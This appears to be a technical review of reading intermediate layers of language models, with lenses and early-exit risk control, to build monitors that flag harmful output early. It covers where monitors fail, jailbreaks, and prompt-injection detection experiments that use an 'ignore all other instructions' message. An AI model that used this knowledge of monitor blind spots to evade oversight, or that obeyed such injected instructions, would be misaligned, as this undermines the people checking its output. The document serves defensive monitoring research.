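When an answer spans several tokens, the first token settles at a late layer and the following ones settle earlier. When Pythia 6.9B recalled a three-token fact such as "New York City", the first token emerged at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. This makes early warning harder for a monitor with a watch list. The words on the list are mostly nouns, and many names of chemicals or weapons take several tokens, so the first token of a name probably settles late. The later tokens settle earlier, but only after the model has begun to write the name.

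The early "the" may come from the tuned lens, which tends to fall back on common words, and not from the model. A simple training bias is unlikely, though, because Gupta and colleagues trained a lens in which "the" counted a thousandth as much as usual, and "the" was still very often the top token in early layers. The logit lens showed mostly rare tokens in the same layers, which the team attributes to its inability to decode those layers, so neither lens supports reading much into a top token at layer 3.

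A different kind of experiment gave similar results for the upper half of the network. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. Around the middle of the network, the logit lens's distribution started to approach the final one, and its top five tokens began to overlap with the model's. The researchers then skipped single layers while the model processed the earlier part of a text, and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the upper half had almost no effect on those positions, except for a few layers at the very top, but the upper layers mattered as much as the lower ones for the current token.

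This matters for both senses of "early". If the upper half of the layers mostly works out the current token, then the information the model carries forward to later tokens is largely in place by the middle. A middle layer would then be a reasonable place to look for signs of where the response is heading, though a poor place to read the next word. The evidence for this is thin, because the study used only ten mathematics problems and included no harmful text.

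Gupta and colleagues conclude that harder predictions use more layers, whereas Csordás and colleagues found that neither harder mathematics problems nor questions with more steps shifted the computation to deeper layers. These results may be compatible, because the studies measured different things. Gupta and colleagues tracked when a word reaches the top of the list, while Csordás and colleagues measured how much each layer affects later computation. A noun can reach the top late even if the model does the same amount of work at every layer.

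### Late reversals

The best-known case of late layers spoiling a good prediction comes from *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023). On 14 classification datasets, the researchers gave models worked examples in which every label was wrong, such as "positive" for a gloomy film review, and then asked for the label of a new text. In the 28-layer GPT-J, predictions after correct and incorrect examples were about equally accurate up to layers 13 and 14, after which their accuracy diverged. With wrong examples, the full model was right 37.4% of the time, compared with 47.7% when the researchers switched off everything after layer 16.

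They traced most of the damage to attention in the late layers, which was copying the wrong labels from the examples. Switching off only the late attention gave 47.6% accuracy, and switching off only the late MLPs gave 38.0%. The effect was much smaller in some models, such as GPT-NeoX, where accuracy rose only from 45.2% to 46.1%.

The logit lens did not work on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on those models with the tuned lens. On a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy after wrong examples again peaked in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. They put the peak at "around 0.4-0.45", which is usually read as a fraction of the depth but could also be the accuracy itself.

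*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) had a model predict sequences from an artificial random process with known probabilities. The tuned lens's predictions were closest to those probabilities in the early-to-middle layers, where they were more accurate than the model's own output. The lens is trained only to match that output, so its training could not have taught it the more accurate predictions. The paper suggests that patterns learned in pretraining dominate in the later layers.

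These results are mixed at best for middle-layer monitors. A monitor has to predict what the model will write, but in Halawi's experiment the middle layers held a better answer than the one the model gave. A monitor reading layer 14 of GPT-J would often have decoded a correct label and let a wrong one through.

A study of forbidden words suggests how the opposite error, a false alarm, could occur. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers numbered 0 to 27, 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the obvious word. The logit lens gave the forbidden word a probability near zero through layer 21, whether or not the model went on to obey. Successes and failures separated only in layers 22 to 27. The probability rose at first in both cases, but it kept rising to the end when the model failed and fell after peaking at around layer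 25 when it succeeded.

The difference was largest on questions where the model would almost certainly have used the word without the instruction to avoid it. In the 438 cases where the model failed to follow the instruction, the word's average final probability was 0.94 without the instruction and 0.86 with it. In the 465 cases where the model succeeded, the average fell from 0.93 to 0.22. If a monitor raised an alarm in all of these cases as soon as the word's probability began to rise, slightly more than half of its alarms would be false.

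The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so the flat stretch up to layer 21 could hide a difference. To check, Rana also copied the model's internal states from a run without the instruction into a run with it. Copying them in early layers had no effect. In layers 20 to 27, copying them raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 in successes and lowered it by up to 0.15 in failures. This is good evidence that the instruction takes effect late, at least in this one model and for single words.

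A model can also encode the right answer internally without outputting it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on counting how often a letter occurs in a word. The models' accuracy was close to chance with three possible answers. Yet a probe on the word's last token recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time at most layers, including when the model's answer was wrong. Probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so part of the information did not reach that position.

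The team also argues that late layers actively lower the probability of the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, the logit lens showed the last layer shifting about 17 percentage points of probability away from the correct count, 9 through attention and 8 through its MLP. The corresponding MLP in Llama 3.2 3B shifted about 7.5 points. But these averages cover only cases in which the model answered wrongly, so a wrong answer had to become more probable than the correct one at some layer. The early encoding is well supported, but it is less clear that "suppression" is the right word for what follows, because the layers may simply be favouring a default such as "1" without using the count.

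Prohibited topics fade in a similar way. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) told models to avoid a concept and trained probes to detect it. Although the models never wrote the concept, it was easiest to detect in roughly layers 1 to 4 and became harder to detect in later layers. When the prompt mentioned the concept without prohibiting it, it stayed easy to detect. Like a watch list, a probe at layer 3 would therefore tend to flag topics the user has ruled out.

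The evidence is weaker for harmful requests themselves. Hoffend (2025), a student who published on the forum LessWrong, measured how far the internal states of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct differ between a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart, then subtracted the difference that a paraphrase alone makes. For plain harmful requests, the remaining difference grew until layers 75 to 77 and then fell by only 6% to 13%. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%.

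Hoffend's post does not establish that the model recognizes a jailbreak and then overrides the recognition, because Hoffend did not test harmless prompts with the same unusual formatting, as the post acknowledges. In the jailbreak example that Hoffend prints, both prompts also ask for the same illicit thing and differ only in the added wrapper, so the signal there measures the wrapper and not the harm. The post is little more than a reason to run the experiment with proper controls.

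In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) found that a model stopped at an early exit can comply with harmful requests at a different rate than the full model, and that the size of the difference varies between model families.

### Topics in the middle, the next word at the end

The Jacobian lens gives different readings of the same layers because it favours words the model might say at any later point. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues divide the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three bands. Up to about 38% of the depth, the readings are mostly noise. From there to about 92%, they show topics and intermediate results. In the last 8% or so, they switch to showing the next token.

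Several measurements change at roughly the same boundaries. The lens's accuracy at predicting the next token is near zero in the early layers, rises slowly through the middle band and rises sharply in the last few layers. In the middle band, the lens's top word tends to stay the same from one position to the next, as expected if it describes the topic. Near the output, the top word changes with almost every token.

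In one example, the team asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". At one position partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successively higher layers. In the final layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word. Someone using the prediction depth of "edly" to choose a layer would have read near the top and missed the arithmetic.

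Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the lower boundary is only a defect of the lens. They blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions, put the blend into ordinary sentences, and measured, without the lens, how close the internal state was to each country's. In early layers, the state moved smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38% of the depth it jumped to one country or the other. The model's processing therefore does change at that depth, but the change settles how it interprets a word in the prompt, which is different from settling its output.

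These percentages may not apply to other models. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found a similar split between early and late layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model for images and text, even with a lens fitted on a single prompt. But that result concerns how the lens's word directions relate to each other, and does not show at which layer usable readings begin.

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, come closer to answering that. They asked models for facts such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, and looked for the unstated country in the models' layers. By one fixed standard, the Jacobian lens reliably revealed such intermediate answers only from about three-quarters of the way through the layers in both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it. In Gemma, the simpler logit lens began to show them at about the same point, so the Jacobian lens revealed them little earlier,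 if at all.

### From decodable to committed

None of this shows that a model's output is settled at the layer where a lens can first decode it. Suppose that after layer 10, the internal state encodes only that a request is about explosives, and that the model refuses 80% of such requests with a sentence that begins "I". A tuned lens will learn to rank "I" as the most likely next token at layer 10 for all of them. When the model refuses, the measured prediction depth may then be 10, even if the computation that determines the refusal happens at layer 25. In the other 20% of cases, the lens is wrong at layer 10, and those are the cases a monitor is meant to catch.

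Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on features that the model ignores. They searched for the directions in the residual stream that affect the lens most. To erase a direction, they replaced the vector's component along it with the average value, so that the component no longer carried information about the text. They then erased the same directions inside the model and measured the change in its output.

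At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the ten most important directions with values from another text and checked whether the lens's prediction and the model's output shifted the same way. Agreement was better in later layers, and better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

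These tests make it unlikely that the tuned lens is reading something irrelevant, but they don't show whether the model has reached the decoded prediction by that layer. In the explosives example, the topic direction would strongly influence both the lens and the model, so the lens would pass the test even though the decision was still 15 layers away. The agreement was also weakest in the early layers, where a monitor would gain the most time, and both models are tiny by current standards.

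Activation patching is a more direct way to find the layer at which a prediction settles. The researcher runs a model on two texts that lead to different answers, copies the internal state at one layer from the first run into the second, and runs the remaining layers. If the second run then gives the first text's answer, the copied state was enough to determine it. *For What Reason?* (2026) did this with sentences that end in "able" or "unable" depending on whether a clause begins with "so" or "yet". In a Llama model, copying the state at the final token began to flip the answer at around layer 15.

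Gupta and colleagues used the same method to check their lens. They copied states from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" into a multiple-choice question with the answers A to D. When they copied states at the lower layers of Pythia 6.9B, the model still answered with a letter. Past a certain layer, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The tuned lens predicted this change well in three of the four models. It failed in Llama 3 8B, partly because "neutral", which was not an allowed answer, kept ranking near the top.

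Other patching experiments have found information that models contain but apparently do not use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained small models to match brackets. The nesting depth could be decoded from the models' internal states, but the models did not need it to answer correctly.

Much larger models show the same gap between what can be decoded and what affects the output. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studied rhyming couplets, in which a model might choose the second rhyme before it starts the second line. Information about upcoming words could be decoded from the models' internal states. Replacing the internal state at the line break with the one from another couplet changed the rhyme in up to 63% of cases in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

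Ni and Zou's experiment is perhaps the closest to a monitor's situation, because the model's output differs from what its internal state indicates. After the model had answered correctly, three scripted "peers" all gave the same wrong answer, and Ni and Zou examined the cases in which the model then switched to it. In Qwen3.5-4B, the country behind the original answer still appeared among the Jacobian lens's top 100 tokens 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated country. The difference was 24 points in Gemma and only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the logit lens, it was 6 points in Qwen3.5-4B and 5 in Gemma.

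The researchers then strengthened the original country's direction to see whether each model would return to its first answer. Qwen3.5-4B and the larger Qwen3.6-27B did, but Gemma did not, although the country was about as readable in Gemma as in the larger Qwen.

A monitor can work without this causal evidence, because it only needs readings that correlate with harmful output. But if a reading correlates with the model's decision and doesn't help cause it, a new kind of prompt or further training can break the correlation, and no one could detect the change from the monitor's past accuracy.

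## How far a middle layer's confidence can be trusted

A lens attaches a probability to every word it decodes from a middle layer, and anyone building a monitor has to decide how far to trust that probability. Researchers have studied this problem longest in early-exit models, which save time by stopping at a middle layer and outputting its prediction when that prediction looks reliable. They have worked out how to limit the rate at which these early predictions differ from the full model's. The same method can limit how often a monitor misses harmful output if a miss is counted as the error.

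### Exiting when the model is confident

In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) built an early-exit system called CALM on a version of Google's T5 model with eight decoder layers. After each layer, CALM computes a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the model outputs that layer's top token and skips the remaining layers.

The team compared three scores. The first is the gap between the two highest probabilities, so a layer that gives "bread" 0.67 and "bomb" 0.24 scores 0.43. The second is the cosine similarity between the layer's vector and the previous layer's, on the theory that a vector that has stopped changing will not change later. The third comes from a small linear classifier trained to predict from a layer's vector whether that layer's top token will match the final layer's.

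The table gives the average number of layers per token and the overall speedup when the team allowed quality to fall by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Confidence score | Summarization | Translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between top two | 1.73 layers, 3.5× | 1.96 layers, 2.7× | 1.65 layers, 1.6× |
| Similarity of vectors | 5.22 layers, 1.6× | 2.72 layers, 1.6× | 2.00 layers, 1.7× |
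| Trained classifier | 2.30 layers, 2.1× | 3.08 layers, 2.0× | 2.59 layers, 1.1× |

The gap usually saved the most layers, but it requires scoring the whole vocabulary after every layer. On summarization this doubled the decoder's operations, but CALM was still faster because the scoring can run alongside the next layer. The similarity score often did worse than using the same number of layers for every token.

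*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) describes an older rule, from 2020, that stops the model once a set number of successive layers agree on a prediction, instead of using a single layer's confidence. In the earlier six-layer example, where the top word switched between "bread" and "bomb", a rule that waited for two agreeing layers would have stopped at layer 5 with the right word.

CALM's gains depended on training every decoder layer to predict the next token, which developers of ordinary chat models don't do. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested models without such training. They used an idealized rule based on how similar each layer's scores actually were to the final ones, and let accuracy fall by up to five points. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this rule could skip 4.7% of the layers in Llama 2 7B but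 only 0.2% in Llama 3 8B and 0.1% in Qwen3-8B. The best result was 7.3%, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

These figures probably understate what a monitor could read early. The rule compared scores across the whole vocabulary and decoded middle layers with the model's own unembedding, as the logit lens does. A monitor needs only the part of the prediction relevant to harm, and it can use a better lens. Still, CALM's results are unlikely to hold for a current chat model.

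### What calibration means

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average difference between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 0.9 confidence, of which 70 are correct, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are correct. The differences are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1.

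A monitor's score can be perfectly calibrated without helping to distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones. If 1% of responses are harmful, for example, a monitor that gives every response a 1% chance of harm is perfectly calibrated. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, make the same point with two equally common classes and a classifier that always assigns a probability of 0.5.

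They also prove that calibrating only the top prediction, as early-exit research usually does, puts no limit on the errors in the other probabilities when there are three or more classes. For example, a layer's 0.7 for "I" may be perfectly calibrated even though its 0.001 for "bomb" should be 0.1. A word on the watch list is usually not the top prediction, so a developer has to check its calibration separately.

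Kubaty and colleagues argue that calibrating each exit separately is not enough, because the decision to stop also depends on whether later layers would do better. If no layer can classify an input correctly, a well-calibrated network has low confidence at every exit and runs all its layers without any benefit. The team trained an exit score that accounts for the later layers' answers, and it gave better accuracy than calibration for the same computation. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) deals with a similar problem in models that reason at length before answering. It adds a second, lower confidence threshold, below which the model gives up.

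Calibration also varies with language. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, gave multiple-choice questions to models from eight families. Llama 3's ECE was 4.6% in English, 23.1% on average in 14 other languages, and 41.9% in Chinese. Calibration improved up to the last layer in English, but in most other languages it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3, and then got worse.

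These results give only limited support for reading a middle layer. The best layers were in the last quarter of the network, and the team measured the probability each layer gave to the model's final answer, which is not available to a monitor in advance. In practice, a threshold set on English text may behave quite differently in Bengali or Korean.

### Early layers that are confident and wrong

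Middle layers tend to be overconfident when decoded with an unembedding matrix trained for the last layer. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (Dau, Khuat and Nguyen, 2026) measured this by fitting a temperature, a number that divides every score before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, so a fitted value well above 1 means they were too extreme. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an ordinary transformer, the fitted temperature was 1.03 at full depth and 1.91 with layers removed from the end. For example, if three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1.91 lowers the top word's probability from 0.67 to 0.51.

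Miscalibration does not necessarily fade gradually with depth. Dau and colleagues also tested a small model of their own that runs its final blocks for eight steps. The fitted temperature was 1.45 after one step, 1.48 after two and 1.44 after four, and fell to 0.91 only after all eight. They attribute this to training at a single depth. In a related experiment, 1,000 further training steps at randomly chosen depths removed most of the miscalibration, while the same amount of extra training at full depth had almost no effect.

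Someone who monitors a finished model usually cannot retrain it. A tuned lens should help, because its training penalizes probabilities that are too extreme, and a developer can also fit a separate temperature for each layer. But changing the temperature doesn't change how a layer ranks the possible words, so it cannot correct a layer that ranks the wrong word first.

Confident errors are common in early layers. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) trained classifiers on the layers of BERT-large, a 24-layer model, to decide whether a sentence answers a question. At layer 4, the classifier gave the wrong label a probability above 0.7 on about 12% of the examples. An exit threshold of 0.7 would have accepted all of these errors.

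Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* that the early layers of four 32-layer Llama models were often confident in wrong answers on eight classification tasks. When the models could exit at any layer, no confidence threshold allowed early exits while preserving accuracy. The team therefore allowed exits only from layer 16 onward. They chose this cutoff by experiment, and it may not suit other tasks.

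A monitor that relied on confidence in these models could therefore have skipped at most half of the layers. A high probability from a lens at layer 8 is weak evidence, but a probe trained to detect harm at that layer might still work, since it does not depend on the layer's confidence in a next word.

### Turning a confidence score into a limit on errors

Risk control, a family of statistical methods, avoids the question of what a confidence score means. It tests what happens at each threshold. The procedure that Schuster and colleagues use for CALM has four steps:

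1. Choose a loss. The simplest is 1 if the early answer differs from the full model's and 0 if they agree.
2. Choose the highest average loss to tolerate, such as 5%.
3. Choose how sure to be that the true average stays below this limit, such as 95%.
4. Collect calibration cases that played no part in training. Test the strictest threshold first, then looser ones in order, and stop at the first failure. Keep the last threshold that passed.

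Suppose 1,000 calibration cases give the following results. The last column is the chance of seeing so few disagreements if the true rate were exactly 5%. A threshold passes if this chance is at most 5%.

| Exit threshold | Disagreements | Chance if the true rate were 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9 | below 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 21 | below 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 34 | about 1% |
| 0.80 | 46 | about 31% |

The developer keeps the threshold at 0.85. The measured rate at 0.80 is 4.6%, under the limit, but a true rate of 5% would often produce such a result. Testing in a fixed order also prevents the developer from trying many thresholds until one passes by luck. If even the strictest threshold fails, the model runs all its layers.

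The number of calibration cases required depends on the error-rate limit. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. About 300 cases without an error are therefore enough to certify, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. A 0.1% limit requires about 3,000, because 0.999ⁿ first drops below 5% at *n* = 2,995. If the calibration cases include one error, the 1% limit requires 473 cases, and if they include two, it requires about 630.

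These numbers assume a loss of either 0 or 1. For a graded loss, such as the difference between two summaries, Schuster and colleagues give a simple formula for the chance in the last column:

*p* = exp(−2*n*(δ − *Ê*)²)

Here δ is the tolerated average loss and *Ê* is the measured one, and the formula applies when *Ê* is below δ. With δ = 0.01 and no measured loss, *p* falls below 5% only after about 15,000 cases. CALM uses a tighter formula, which needs only 299 cases under the same conditions. A developer who finds that certification takes an unreasonable amount of data should check the formula before collecting more.

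Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, applied risk control to a wider range of models and distinguished two risks. The performance gap is the average loss of the early answers minus that of the full model's answers, both measured against the correct answers, so estimating it requires calibration cases with known answers. Consistency risk treats the full model's answer as correct, so estimating it requires only inputs.

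They also offer a weaker guarantee, which needs less data because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets. For a loss of 0 or 1, a threshold passes if (errors + 1) / (*n* + 1) is at most the limit. With 100 cases and a 5% limit, this allows four errors, whereas certification at 95% confidence allows one.

On image classification with 100 calibration images and a 5% limit on the performance gap, the weaker guarantee cut the number of layers by an average of 61% across four models, while a guarantee at 90% confidence cut it by 46%.

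Controlling errors in the probabilities was harder than controlling errors in the answers. On a task that labels every pixel of a street scene, a 1% limit on the loss of labelling quality allowed savings of up to 10%, while a 1% limit on errors in the predicted probabilities allowed none. A guarantee about top answers would not cover a monitor that compares a word's probability with an alarm threshold.

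### Where these limits fail

All these guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration cases. An attacker who invents a new kind of jailbreak deliberately changes the inputs, and Jazbec and colleagues leave input changes in general to future work.

Bajpai and Hanawal tested four methods on dialogue summaries with a 1% limit on the performance gap, and all four exceeded it. The gap was 4.3% for CALM, 4.2% for the method of Jazbec and colleagues, 8.1% for a third method, and 1.5% for Bajpai and Hanawal's own. With a 5% limit, only the third method exceeded the limit, at 8.6%, and with a 10% limit all four stayed within it.

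These failures are a little puzzling, because risk control should fall back on the full model when no threshold passes, and the gap would then be zero. Either the test cases differed from the calibration cases or the experiment did not apply the methods exactly as their designers intended. The result is therefore better evidence about how the methods perform when other people use them than about the mathematics behind them. Bajpai and Hanawal also note that even a very high fixed threshold lowered the usual score for summaries by about two points.

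Their own method keeps adjusting the threshold during use, without labels. It multiplies the model's confidence by a learned estimate of how reliable that confidence is, then subtracts a penalty for each layer used. It came closest to the 1% limit, but its theoretical guarantee holds only if the reliability estimate is accurate, which is hard to check on unfamiliar inputs.

Another experiment added noise to images that a model had to caption. Between the lowest and highest noise levels, CALM's score for caption quality fell from 39.1 to 31.5. Most of this drop came from the full model's own decline, from 43.1 to 36.4. But CALM's speedup rose from 1.55 to 1.72, and the other four early-exit methods also got faster. The models were exiting earlier on images that they described worse, when ideally they would exit later. A monitor that relies on low confidence to recognize strange inputs could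 fail in the same way.

Relying on averages is another weakness. Wynn and colleagues gave models a mixture of helpful and misleading context, such as worked examples with correct or incorrect labels. They defined loss as the model's error with the context minus its error without it. If no layer is confident enough, the model answers without the context. The method kept the average loss below the chosen limit on every task.

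Suppose helpful context lowers the error rate by 10 points and misleading context raises it by 15. Over an equal mixture, the average increase is 2.5 points, which is within a 5% limit even though the increase on the misleading half is far above it. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for misleading context alone. In their experiments, the loss on that half could exceed the limit even when they stopped counting improvements from helpful context.

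They also tested a question-answering model, which ignored the context on 3.0% of questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of questions with helpful ones. They present this as selective intervention, and when the model ignored a misleading passage, its answer was better 71% of the time. But if ignoring the context were used as an alarm for misleading passages, it would catch only 3 in 100 and raise a false alarm on about 1 in 100 questions with helpful passages.

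### Counting missed harm instead of disagreement

For a safety monitor, the biggest problem is the choice of loss. Consistency risk is zero whenever the early answer matches the full model's, so a model that reliably writes bomb recipes has zero consistency risk if its top-ranked words are the same at layer 16 as at layer 32. The performance gap has a similar weakness because it counts only the errors that early exit adds to the full model's.

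A monitor can also have a low average error rate and still miss harmful responses when they are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration responses are harmful, and a monitor's early verdict is correct on the 990 harmless ones but misses all 10 harmful ones. Its error rate is 1%, low enough to certify a 2% limit at 95% confidence.

A better loss is 1 if the response is harmful and the monitor raised no alarm, and 0 otherwise. The average must run over harmful responses only. If it ran over all responses and 1% of them were harmful, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have an average loss of just 1%. The quantity to control is therefore

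miss rate(λ) = P(no alarm at threshold λ | the response is harmful)

Here λ is the alarm threshold, so a higher λ means fewer alarms. The developer starts with a threshold so low that every response triggers an alarm, then raises it until the test fails. The sample sizes are the same as before but now count harmful responses. Certifying a 1% miss rate at 95% confidence takes about 300 harmful responses without a miss, and a 5% miss rate takes 59. A threshold that flags everything always passes the test, so the developer also needs a limit on false alarms, measured on harmless responses.

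A guarantee about one group of examples can be mistaken for a guarantee about another. *LYNX* (2025) uses a probe to decide when a reasoning model can stop thinking, which saves tokens instead of layers. It sets the threshold using the probe's scores at points where the model already had the correct answer. As described, this limits the share of correct stopping points that the probe rejects, although the paper presents it as a limit on wrong stops. Suppose the probe's scores were random and half of the points were correct. A threshold that accepted 95% of the correct points would also accept about 95% of the incorrect ones, so about half of the stops would be wrong. Similarly, calibrating a monitor on harmful responses limits the share of them it misses, but not the share of its alarms that are false.

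The new loss also needs labels that consistency risk does not. The model has to finish each response without interruption, and a person or a judge model then has to decide whether the text is harmful. Labels on the prompts are not enough, because the model will refuse some harmful requests and may answer others harmlessly. If the alarm has to come before the harm, the labels must also mark where the harm begins, and an alarm after that point counts as a miss. The cases should also be independent, because ten responses to each of 30 prompts contain much less information than one response to each of 300.

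Collecting enough harmful responses takes a lot of sampling. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample needs about 300,000 responses to contain 300 harmful ones. A developer can write attack prompts instead, but the guarantee then covers only the same kinds of attacks in the same proportions.

A cheaper option, which needs no human labels, is to apply consistency risk to two monitors, one at layer 16 and one at the last layer. The loss is 1 when the last-layer monitor flags a response and the layer-16 monitor does not, and it is averaged over all responses that the last-layer monitor flags. This limits the share of last-layer alarms that the developer loses by reading early, but the early monitor may still miss every harmful response that the later one misses. Using a judge model to supply the labels creates a similar gap. If the judge overlooks one harmful response in 20, that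 response never enters the calibration set, and a certified miss rate of 1% applies only to the other 19.

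## Warnings decoded from the prompt before the first token

Labelled harmful responses are expensive to collect, so some researchers have tried to build detectors without them. These detectors learn how a model's intermediate predictions usually develop while it processes ordinary prompts, and flag prompts on which the predictions develop differently. They can do this before the model writes its first token. In tests, they often distinguished attacks from everyday prompts almost perfectly. But when one team tested its detector with harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, it did worse than guessing.

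### From lens readings to an alarm

The detector starts from a trajectory, a series of lens readings across the layers or across the positions in the prompt. It reduces the trajectory to a few numbers and compares them with the corresponding numbers for ordinary prompts.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and after each of four layers a lens gives the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Two ordinary prompts give (0.1, 0.5, 1.2, 1.8) and (0.2, 0.4, 1.0, 1.5), which are about 0.4 apart in straight-line distance. A new prompt gives (0.1, 0.3, 3.5, 6.0), which is 4.8 from the nearer of the two, about 12 times the distance between them. It is clearly unusual, although "yes" leads at every layer for all three prompts.

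The local outlier factor, a standard algorithm, makes this kind of comparison with more neighbours. Another, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random values and counts the splits needed to separate one prompt from the rest. Unusual prompts need fewer splits. Both algorithms work without examples of attacks, but they flag anything rare, so if the ordinary prompts were all in English, a harmless question in Welsh might well raise an alarm.

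### Detecting an injected instruction

Belrose and colleagues tried this approach on prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts an instruction into a prompt to override the original instruction. They gave Pythia 12B questions from nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added message. The message told the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer, which the team picked at random.

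The team used the tuned lens to record the log-probability of each answer option at every layer. Pythia 12B has 36 layers, so a question with four options gives roughly 144 numbers. They fitted both outlier detectors only on prompts without the message, then tested them on new prompts with and without it. For comparison, they tested a method that uses no lens. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the model's middle-layer vectors on normal prompts and measures how far a new vector lies from the centre, giving less weight to directions in which the vectors normally vary a lot.

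The table gives the AUROC for each method. The lens columns show the isolation forest first and the local outlier factor second.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Distance at one layer | Accuracy without → with the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MNLI | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.95, 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.93, 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
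| QQP | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SST-2 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.78, 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |
| MC TACO | 0.74, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) |
| ARC-Easy | 0.59, 0.73 | 0.53, 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.71, 0.81 | 0.73, 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| SciQ | 0.62, 0.64 | 0.75, 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |

With the tuned lens, detection was almost perfect on the first five tasks, which ask the model to classify a sentence or a pair of texts. On the two ARC tasks and SciQ, which consist of science questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.81. Belrose and colleagues observe that detection was nearly perfect where the attack pushed accuracy well below chance. This fits BoolQ but doesn't explain all the results. On SST-2, detection was perfect even though accuracy fell only to about chance. On MC TACO, the tuned lens reached an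 AUROC of only 0.74 even though the attack worked very well.

The distance at one layer matched or beat the tuned lens on eight of the nine tasks. In this experiment, then, the middle-layer vector already held the evidence of the attack, and decoding it into the probabilities of a few answers kept only part of that evidence. Belrose and colleagues suspect that combining the two methods would work better than using either alone.

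The test was also easy. Every attack used the same sentence, so a filter that searched for that sentence would have scored 1.00 on all nine tasks. The normal prompts within each task were also similar, whereas a detector for a public chatbot would have to distinguish attacks from homework, code, poetry and medical questions in dozens of languages. The injected instruction was not harmful in itself, since it only made the model fail a quiz.

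Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 on GPT-2 and on Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used the same nine tasks and added LogiQA, a set of logic puzzles. On the five easy tasks, the plain logit lens averaged 0.995 on the two smaller models and 0.999 on the largest, almost the same as the trained lenses. They think the tuned lens's large advantage in the original experiment was specific to Pythia.

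Across all ten tasks, the better lens depended on the model. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the logit lens averaged 0.920 and a full-rank tuned lens 0.898. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the team's low-rank trained lens averaged 0.889 and the logit lens 0.862. Most of the trained lens's advantage came from knowledge questions, where it scored 0.80 against 0.68 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 against 0.56 on SciQ. These figures come from only 200 examples per task.

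Every lens, including the full-rank one, was weak on the knowledge questions. A likely reason is that the answer options change with every question, which makes normal trajectories differ so much from one another that an attacked one hardly stands out. A general-purpose chatbot would have the same problem to a greater degree. Failed attacks are an unlikely explanation, because the message made the smaller Llama give the planted answer on a median of 93% of examples per task and the larger one on a median of 100%, though the attack may have worked less well on a few tasks.

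### Following uncertainty along the prompt

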